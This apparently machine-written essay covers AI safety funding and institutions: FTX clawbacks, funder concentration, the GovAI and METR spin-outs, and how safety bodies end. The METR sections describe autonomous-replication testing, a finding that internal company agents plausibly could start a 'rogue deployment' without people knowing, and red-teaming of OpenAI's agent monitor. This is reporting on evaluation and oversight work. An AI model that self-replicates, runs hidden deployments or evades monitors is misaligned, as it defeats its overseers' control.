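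*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety by August, after five months. At that pace, it would have given more in a year than the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave in all of 2023.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" and that they had basic questions about whether the business that had funded them was legitimate. Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud at FTX.

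At least three of the five people who signed that letter went on to other organizations that worked on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. Avital Balwit joined Anthropic and became chief of staff to its chief executive. Will MacAskill later moved to Forethought.

### Clawback

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its assets pass to an estate, which collects as much as it can for the people the company owes. American law lets the estate cancel some of the payments the company made before the bankruptcy and demand the money back, a process called clawback.

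A bankrupt company's estate can reclaim gifts more easily than payments to suppliers, who gave the company something of equal value in return. The estate can often reclaim a gift made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was already insolvent or was defrauding its creditors, even if the charity knew nothing about it. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX went bankrupt, so all its grants fell within that period.

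The largest known settlement was with Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist organizations. According to their *EV updates*, the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Part of this was FTX's own money, and the rest came from funds whose original donor had agreed to this use. Effective Ventures did not name the donor, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, guessed in *habryka's quick takes* that it was Open Philanthropy.

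The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. It returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC found the decision easy because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money.

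The estate sometimes accepted less than the full amount. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had received $1.5 million through another organization. The estate asked the two organizations for half each, minus costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds so that nobody would try to recover the money from the charities it had passed it to.

These published sums total less than $29 million. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* puts FTX's philanthropic giving at $190 million, so the grantees either kept most of it or returned it without public notice. Small recipients were often not worth suing, as a comment in Habryka's thread pointed out, citing a court document about one of the Effective Ventures settlements.

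The FTX estate's deadline for filing new lawsuits against grantees passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees should be safe if the estate had not sued them by then and they had not signed an agreement extending the deadline. Until then, a careful grantee had to assume it might owe the money in its bank account.

FTX's customers did much better than expected. Most were due to receive about 118% of what they had held, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024), although they missed most of the later rise in the price of bitcoin. Some of that money came from FTX's stake in Anthropic. FTX had invested $500 million in the company in 2021, and the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised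 to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). The estate could sell its Anthropic shares, but nonprofits have no shares, so it could recover FTX's gifts to them only by asking for the money back.

### What happened to the grantees

According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, the New York Times found that FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organizations. Without Anthropic, the total is a little over $30 million, which fits the other estimate. There seems to be no comparable count of projects that closed, shrank or never started.

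Grantees had good reasons to keep quiet. People at the affected organizations would discuss their fears of clawback only anonymously, and readers of the post about the lawsuit deadline were asked to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. The later history of some named grantees can still be partly traced.

| Grantee | FTX money | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ought, for its research tool Elicit | $5 million | The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also funded Ought |
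| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | Still operating in 2026 |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University, for alignment theory | $1.5 million | Unclear |
| ARC | $1.25 million | Other supporters filled the gap; SFF gave its evaluations team $325,000 in 2023 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a training program | $490,000 | Unclear |
| AI Impacts, for its survey of AI researchers | $250,000 | SFF gave it $341,000 in 2023 |

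SFF distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in AI companies. SFF may have planned to support some of these groups anyway, so its grants show only that other money was available. Lightcone had a harder time than ARC because it had spent almost everything on offices for researchers and two online forums. Lightcone says it offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

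None of the organizations in the table seems to have closed because of FTX, but the table is biased toward survivors, because established organizations have other donors and publish accounts of what happened to them. Nearly half of the Future Fund's grants were for less than $50,000. Someone who had expected such a grant to pay for a year of study could have taken another job, and nobody would have recorded it as a loss to AI safety. Some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, and others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting (ABI, 2023).

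The Future Fund's practice of letting individual regrantors make their own decisions has outlasted the fund. Manifund, a grantmaking platform founded in 2023, uses the same approach. SFF now has around 40 people who can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

### How much comes from Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the best current comparison with other philanthropic funders, though several of its numbers are estimates.

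| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |

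On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives Coefficient's own total for 2025 as $351 million, which covers a narrower set of grants and would make its share 69%. The 2026 share is less certain because it depends on how much other funders spend by the end of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Without the foundation's expected $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

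The table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so it mostly covers money available to independent nonprofits and academics. It also counts some money twice, and the funders are less independent of each other than they look. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient's work, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka announced in July. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient.

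However, over $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, across all its causes, came from donors other than the foundation Moskovitz runs with his wife, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### New money in 2025 and 2026

Most of the growth has come from existing funders. Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is five times what the Future Fund gave to the whole field.

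Some new donors have also appeared. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. In October Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which is useful because many experiments now need more chips than a nonprofit can afford. But when Manifund first published its figures, in the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it noted that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors.

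Far more money could follow when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets for all causes. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much of it would come to Coefficient.

That money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on the price of AI shares. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future giving from just two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. If investors lost confidence in AI, both would shrink. FTX's grantees also depended on a fortune tied to one company in a volatile industry, although fraud made FTX's collapse much worse than a fall in share prices would be.

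### Is one large donor a danger or a safeguard?

Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that AI wealth should go towards building rivals to Coefficient. He advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund, and he admits that he would benefit if donors took this advice. His test for whether a field relies too much on one funder is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if that funder withdrew. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees have no such alternative.

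The danger he describes exists even if the funder stays solvent. One program officer's decision can determine whether an organization survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. The field also inherits a single funder's blind spots, and the funder's staff shortages delay grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about hiring at Coefficient, explains that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

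Having more funders has drawbacks. New foundations would probably hire experienced staff away from existing ones and make worse decisions at first, and two funders might unknowingly pay for the same project. Each additional funder also gives a harmful project another chance to find a backer, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Lewars replies that he wants perhaps a dozen large funders who share information, and that a single dominant funder can also make harmful grants, with no funder of similar standing to dissuade it.

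The best argument for a large, committed donor is what Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed in 2022. It offered help to grantees that FTX had stranded, and it could act quickly because it already knew the field and its money did not depend on FTX. Many small donors would have struggled to do the same. It is unclear how many grantees Open Philanthropy rescued, or how many would have found money elsewhere.

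But the rescue was possible because the field had a second large funder that could pay. In 2023 Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave about $76 million to AI safety, more than twice what the Future Fund had given before August 2022. Losing Coefficient today would be much harder to absorb. To replace the $1 billion expected from it in 2026, all the other funders on Manifund's list would have to more than double their giving, and some of them rely partly on Moskovitz themselves.

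Coefficient is very unlikely to fail as FTX did. Moskovitz and his wife have been giving since 2011, and their wealth comes mainly from Facebook, not from customers' deposits. Coefficient could more plausibly change its priorities, and it would probably give some notice and not demand repayment. Grantees would then have time to look for other donors, but one that needed $20 million a year would still have very few to ask.

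## Organizations that left their host early: GovAI and METR

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford in 2021, when its director wanted to take a job at DeepMind. Two years later METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, left the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where it started. Both are still operating.

### How GovAI left Oxford

Allan Dafoe, who taught the international politics of AI at Oxford, set up GovAI inside FHI in 2018. It grew out of two earlier groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. DeepMind later had a senior role for Dafoe, but the university would not let him hold both posts. GovAI said that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on such a dual appointment, so it had decided to become an independent nonprofit.

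The group had already considered a separate nonprofit. It expected "much lower administrative overhead" and more freedom to start new activities, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Its announcement doesn't mention the freeze on FHI's hiring, which had begun the year before. The freeze may still have been one reason it left, since a group that hoped to stay on good terms with Oxford had little to gain from complaining in public.

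The wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, and GovAI relaunched on 28 October. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its temporary fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money for a new group. GovAI kept its name and mission. It is unclear whether GovAI made any agreement with Oxford about rights to earlier work, but its website linked to its existing research agenda during the move, so it evidently felt free to keep using the agenda.

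The staff moved gradually. GovAI had named five people from FHI who would probably take part if the university approved, and by the relaunch all five had a role or were about to start one. The core team had ten members. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team, and the two organizations had offices in the same building.

Under the original plan, Dafoe would keep leading GovAI, with a co-leader, while he worked at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement objected that an employee of an AI company would then help run research on how governments should regulate such companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that no single sector (industry, government or academia) would have a majority on its board. By October Dafoe had become president, an advisory role,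 and Garfinkel led the organization.

GovAI's current budget and headcount are unclear. *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists three donors up to July 2022: Open Philanthropy (nearly $3 million), SFF (a little over $600,000) and Effective Altruism Funds (about $170,000). In June 2025 GovAI opened an office in London and left Oxford altogether. Its researchers have published in journals such as *Science* and *International Organization*, and it still trains junior researchers.

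### GovAI and the part of FHI that stayed

| | GovAI | The rest of FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position after 2021 | Independent nonprofit | Part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy |
| Hiring in October 2021 | Advertising for a chief of staff and research fellows | Frozen, with occasional exceptions |
| Largest donor | Open Philanthropy, nearly $3 million by July 2022 | Open Philanthropy, £13.3 million in 2018 alone |
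| Subject | AI governance | AI safety, biosecurity, brain emulation, alien life and much else |
| Director | Ben Garfinkel | Nick Bostrom |
| Outcome | Moved to London in 2025 | Closed in April 2024 |

In the autumn of 2021, GovAI was recruiting while FHI, in the same building, mostly could not. FHI had received several times as much money as GovAI from the same donor, so a lack of funding doesn't explain why FHI shrank and GovAI did not. If GovAI had stayed with its host, it would have needed the faculty's permission for every appointment and would probably have shrunk too.

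Leaving also protected GovAI from FHI's later troubles. When Oxford suspended Bostrom in 2023 over his old email, FHI's staff could not discuss their own future with the university. By then GovAI had its own director and did not need to discuss its future with Oxford.

But demand for the two groups' work also differed. ChatGPT came out a year after GovAI's relaunch, and governments soon wanted advice on AI policy. There was no comparable demand for research on brain emulation or the absence of aliens. A governance group might have found donors in 2023 even with mediocre managers, and the rest of FHI might have struggled to fund its stranger projects even after an orderly departure from Oxford.

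GovAI was also easier to move than FHI. It had a team of ten, a single subject and a director who was leaving anyway. When FHI's senior staff discussed leaving Oxford, they had already lost several colleagues, including Tanya Singh, who had held the institute's operations together and was the kind of administrator they would have needed to set up a charity.

The comparison therefore suggests only that a group that already has willing donors is probably right to leave a host that has stopped it from hiring, and that leaving is easier before the best administrators resign. A philosopher at FHI without such donors would have left a reluctant faculty but then had to search for money. One success also doesn't show how often spin-outs survive, because groups that leave their university and run out of money a year later seldom publish a history.

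### How METR left ARC

METR began as ARC Evals, a small project that Beth Barnes ran at ARC. ARC's head, Paul Christiano, advised the project, but it described itself as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work. ARC Evals tested whether an AI model could keep running on a rented server, earn money and copy itself, which the project called autonomous replication.

The testers gave a model some tools and a task, such as installing another language model on a server. The model proposed one action at a time. The testers carried out the safe actions, simulated the results of the unsafe ones, and told the model what happened. When the model sent an email, one of the researchers received it and replied. Even the best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps.

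In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit named METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR's *Updates* explains briefly that its "incubation period" at ARC was ending. There is no sign of a quarrel. ARC wasn't threatening to close the team, so METR's case is weak evidence that leaving early saves a team from closure, but better evidence that a host can plan from the start for a project to leave.

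Barnes led METR until April 2024, when Emma Abele became executive director and Barnes moved to head of research. METR lists ARC Evals' publications among its own, and an old ARC web address still opens METR's pages. As with GovAI, it is unclear whether ARC and METR signed anything about the rights to that work, but METR still uses it.

METR has grown a lot since. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative run from the conference organization TED, gave it its first large institutional support in 2024. In the six months to August 2026, donors committed around $71 million, about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing center, though METR may spend the money over several years. METR lists at least 25 technical staff and seven people in operations.

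In September 2023, weeks before the separation, ARC Evals set out the basic parts of one of its most influential ideas, the responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance what safeguards it will need once its models reach certain abilities. By February 2025, at least eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies for their most capable models.

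METR's best-known measurement is the length of tasks AI agents can complete, judged by how long those tasks take a person. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR also ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Three years earlier, METR was testing whether a model could set up software on a server.

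### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's deepest access so far came in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

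METR saw the amount of computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training, unreleased models' test scores, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Companies usually hide such details from rivals and the public.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

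The main published evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A skeptical reader with only these numbers could still believe very little had changed.

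METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a study of dangerous acceleration shouldn't cause more of it. But Anthropic made that judgment itself, and nobody outside the company can check whether each deletion was necessary.

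In return, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some deletions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's description of it.

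There are some reasons to trust it. Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result was not simply what METR's people already believed. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

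Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them an acceptable trade-off for getting the report. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version. The US government's testing center has stopped publishing assessments of American models, so for now the public learns more about Anthropic's internal progress from a charity's redacted report than from the government.

In October Anthropic widened the arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

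Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit.

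He is right about authority, and he has a point about staffing, since two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. The charge that METR is not meaningfully independent is harder to reconcile with its public disagreement over the warning threshold. It may still be true in ways that are hard to see, for instance if METR's staff choose gentler questions because they want Anthropic to invite them back.

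### What independence cost

GovAI gave up its standing as an Oxford research centre and its place in a university that can train doctoral students and award degrees. Its summer fellowship lasts three months, long enough for one research project but much shorter than a doctorate. METR gave up less because its host, ARC, was not a university.

Both now depend on donors. Open Philanthropy had provided nearly 80% of the roughly $3.8 million GovAI received from its three listed sources by July 2022, so GovAI had left FHI's host but still had the same main funder. METR has a wider range of supporters, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

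METR refuses money from AI companies. Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from their individual employees, within limits, but it now bans these too. The ban may cost METR a lot of money, because much of the new funding for AI safety could come from people who own shares in the AI companies they work for. METR also competes with these companies for researchers, and Barnes named researchers' "skyrocketing" pay as one reason it needs to raise more.

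A separate organization must also handle its own security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A team inside Anthropic or OpenAI could have relied on the company's security staff.

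Neither organization has a guaranteed role in government or company decisions. GovAI advises officials who want its advice. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, and OpenAI let one METR employee spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its AI agents. Each of these required someone else's agreement. If the companies withdrew theirs, METR would keep its staff, methods and $71 million but would have to go back to studying publicly available models.

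## Why safety institutions have been fragile under universities, companies and governments

FHI, the Superalignment team and both government institutes each had a host that could close or redirect them without anyone else's consent. No host can close GovAI or METR, though they still need other people's cooperation.

| Case | Host, and age at the event | Who decided | Stated reason | Other likely reasons | First clear warning | What persisted |
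|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, closed April 2024 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, 19 years | The faculty and university | Oxford reviews how it organizes research | Clash of cultures, heavy administration, perhaps reputation | Hiring freeze, over three years before | Ideas; staff, mostly scattered |
| Global Priorities Institute, closed July 2025 | Same faculty, 7 years | Unclear | None | Unclear | None in public | Papers and research agendas |
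| Superalignment, dissolved May 2024 | OpenAI, 10 months | Management | Safety work should sit closer to model development | Its leader's failed attempt to remove the chief executive; competition for chips | That leader's absence, six months before | Published methods; a similar project at Anthropic |
| Mission Alignment, dissolved February 2026 | OpenAI, 16 months | Management | Routine reorganization | Unclear | None in public | Unclear |
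| UK institute, renamed February 2025 | Technology department, 15 months | Peter Kyle | The name fits existing priorities | Pleasing Washington | Change of government, seven months before | Staff and most testing, without bias |
| US institute, renamed June 2025 | NIST, 19 months | Howard Lutnick | Freeing innovators from limits | Distance from Biden | Repeal of Biden's order, over four months before | Testing, agreements, consortium |
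| FTX Future Fund, ended November 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, under 9 months | Staff resigned as FTX failed | It could not honor its grants | Fraud at FTX | Days at most | The regranting method |
| GovAI, left in 2021 | Oxford, 3 years | Its leaders | Oxford would not let the director hold two posts | The hiring freeze | The freeze, a year before | Name, mission and core team |
| METR, left December 2023 | ARC, age unclear | ARC and the team | Its incubation was over | None apparent | Announcement, three months before | Staff and methods |

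Most of these warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight. A change of government preceded both the British institute's renaming and its growth. Changes of director are no better a guide. In April 2026, 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office to strengthen the Japanese institute, named Adam Beaumont as head of the British institute and Austin Mayron as head of the American one. By November neither man held the post, but the British institute was advising the prime minister while the American one had only an acting director. A hiring freeze is a better warning, because the freeze itself does damage and staff can see it happening.

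### Universities: control over contracts

FHI's decline shows how a department that controls hiring and fundraising can end a research unit, but not why it would want to. One possible reason is that the unit's growth gives the department more administrative work and little benefit. Suppose a donor gives a unit enough money to hire 20 people. The department has to run the hiring panels, manage the contracts and answer for any scandal. If the new staff do not teach its students or publish in journals it respects, and the grant does not pay for extra administrators, the gift leaves the department worse off.

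The Global Priorities Institute is the hardest case for this explanation. It did the kind of academic work the faculty valued, so if units survived by being useful to their department, it should have outlived FHI. But it may have ended for an unrelated reason.

FHI also lasted far longer than any of the company teams or government institutes in the table, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has operated in Cambridge since 2012, so universities don't look like worse hosts than companies or governments. The explanation works better for units that grow quickly on outside money inside a department that gains little from it. FHI's trouble with the faculty got worse in 2018, the year of its largest grant, though the faculty's change of chair that year may have mattered more.

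### Companies: chips, sponsors and release dates

In an AI company, safety research competes for chips and staff with products that can earn money much sooner, and nobody outside the company can enforce a promise like the one made to Superalignment. Competition for computing power can explain why Superalignment struggled, but it cannot explain every case. Google DeepMind is under the same pressures, and its safety team has lasted about ten years. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team even though advising product designers probably took few chips.

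Whether a team had a senior sponsor explains more of the cases. Shane Legg stayed at DeepMind, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lost Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI also ended its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left, and its Mission Alignment team when Joshua Achiam moved to another job. The exception is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which outlasted several heads, apparently because major releases depended on its tests. So a company team probably needs either a powerful sponsor or work that must be finished before the next product can be released.

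The sponsor theory is too easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any team that survives has some senior person who can be credited for it. A fairer test would be to name the sponsors of today's safety teams and see which teams survive after their sponsor leaves.

### Governments: what one executive makes, the next can remake

No statute protected the British or American institute, so a new minister could change either one with an announcement. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) helps estimate the risk by tracking 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Those created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by the executive. The risk of termination rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the agency's founder, and roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

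The US institute had all three disadvantages in 2025 but survived. Multiplying the estimates (1.67 × 2 × 2) gives it between six and seven times the risk of an agency with a statute, a friendly president and a divided government. This figure is only a rough guide because Lewis's data stop in 1997 and leave out research bodies.

Closing a government body is difficult and very hard to reverse. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) lists some of the difficulties: severance pay, concessions to the agency's supporters and disruption while somebody else takes over the work. Kyle and Lutnick got much of what they wanted by changing a name and a mandate, which took almost no money or effort. A company can dissolve a team about as easily as it can rename one. This may be one reason OpenAI's teams disappeared while the government institutes changed their names.

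Studies of Britain give mixed results on whether political turnover endangers public bodies. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) examined executive agencies, which carry out a department's work at some distance from ministers. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Kyle's decision to rebrand a predecessor's project as his own fits this pattern. Meeting its targets did not make an agency safer. But Greasley and Hanretty (2016) looked at Britain's arm's-length bodies more broadly and found that a change of governing party did not raise the risk of termination. Terminations were more common under right-wing governments and under heavily indebted ones.

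The British AI Security Institute grew under three prime ministers. According to the Japanese plan, it has more than 200 staff, about 90 of them experts, and a target of 300. Its website calls it a directorate, which means it is part of a government department and has less distance from ministers than an executive agency. If weak legal protection makes a body fragile, the institute should have been one of the most fragile.

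Whether a body without a statute declines therefore depends on who is in power, and each British prime minister so far has wanted the institute. Britain's way of organizing the work may also have helped. An annual report by J-AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that Britain put policy and technical decisions in one ministry, while in the United States the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST shared them. A British minister could therefore take credit for the institute's success more easily than an American one. The American institute was also much smaller, with about 30 people in 2024 and a target of 80.

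A statute doesn't guarantee survival either. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and abolished it in 1995 after Republicans won control. Public bodies can also end while the party that created them is in power. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 bodies that the US government set up between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal of President Roosevelt, a Democrat. Of those that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress, partly because Democrats were in power for most of the years when these bodies were young.

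Growth doesn't secure an institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House interrupted the British institute's access for about two weeks, although nothing had changed in Britain. Japan's institute lacked capacity instead. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but in April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office admitted that the institute had too few people and too little money to build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations. Until then it had mostly written guides for companies.

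### How long government bodies usually last

Lewis found that most of the government agencies he studied had ended by 1997. Political scientists had long believed that government bodies almost never disappear. Their main evidence was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that only 27 of 175 American bodies that existed in 1923 (15%) had gone by 1973.

Some of the published figures need correcting. Lewis writes that 62% of his agencies ended, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. He also describes Kaufman's result as 27 deaths out of 421, which would be a death rate of 6%, but that total seems to include bodies founded after 1923. The relevant figure is the 15% that Boin and colleagues report, which is the share of the 1923 bodies that died.

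The two studies differ mainly in which agencies they counted. Kaufman compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940 would be missing from both lists. Many of the agencies he counted were already old in 1923 and did work that every state needs. He also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be more secure than independent ones. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis counted agencies from the year they began, including those that soon closed.

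Lewis's data include 251 agency deaths over 6,550 agency-years (one for each year that each agency existed), an average risk of 3.8% a year. That is more than ten times the rate among the bodies Kaufman studied. At a steady 3.8%, half of a group of new agencies would be gone after about 18 years, which is close to the 19 years FHI lasted, though FHI was not a government body.

Other studies also find that government bodies often die. Of the 63 New Deal bodies, 16 still existed in 2007, and just over half had lasted no more than 12 years. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of businesses, nonprofits and public bodies and found the highest average death rate in the US federal government. Glor had expected businesses to have the highest rate.

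However, a dead agency's work often continues. Lewis counts the Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, as dead because another board absorbed it a year later. He does not count a body as dead if it only changes its name or moves as a whole to a larger agency, but he does if it changes its name, location and function. By that rule the American institute is clearly alive, since it never left NIST. The British institute has now changed all three, though not all at once, so a strict reader could count it as dead even though it is the healthier of the two. *Organizational Demography*, a reference article, treats even a new name as a significant act of political control. Its example is the Dutch air traffic agency, whose new name in 1998 marked its shift from domestic to European work.

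### Young organizations

Most of the bodies in the comparison table were under four years old when they closed, changed or left. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described a "liability of newness". A new organization is more likely to fail than an older one because it has to build trust among strangers, find money and work out its routines all at once.

Some later researchers found a "liability of adolescence", in which an organization lives on its starting money at first and is most at risk when that runs out. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, suspected that these studies had missed the earliest failures, because they relied on official registers of firms and many start-ups die before registering. Using a survey that had screened more than 31,000 Americans to find people just starting a business, Yang and Aldrich found a much higher early failure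 rate than previous research had. What founders did after starting, such as raising more money and setting up routines, mattered more than most of the advantages they began with.

Government safety institutes differ from small businesses and may follow the adolescent pattern, in which the risk of closure rises for the first few years and then falls. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk to American agencies was highest about five years after they began. They think politicians need time to find out whether an agency is any good before they go to the trouble of closing it. The British and American institutes are three years old, so if they follow this pattern, their risk will be highest in about two years.

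It is unclear whether being close to the head of government would help safety institutions survive. In one of Boin and colleagues' analyses, closeness to the president protected a New Deal body for about four years, then put it at greater risk. When they measured closeness another way, the pattern reversed. Neither result is firm enough to predict what will happen to the British institute in the prime minister's office.

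### The selection problem

These cases are well known because the institutions were closed, reorganized or renamed. If 100 safety organizations each had a 3.8% chance of ending every year, no higher than the rate for ordinary American agencies, about 11 would be gone within three years. A history of only those 11 would make the whole field look unusually fragile.

National AI safety institutes are one of the few groups that can be counted without this bias. J-AISI (2026) lists ten members of the international network in July 2026, including Britain and the United States. The table below shows the other eight and India, which is not a member.

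| Place | Name | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | Active and growing |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Active; held a workshop with Japan in October 2026 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Network member |
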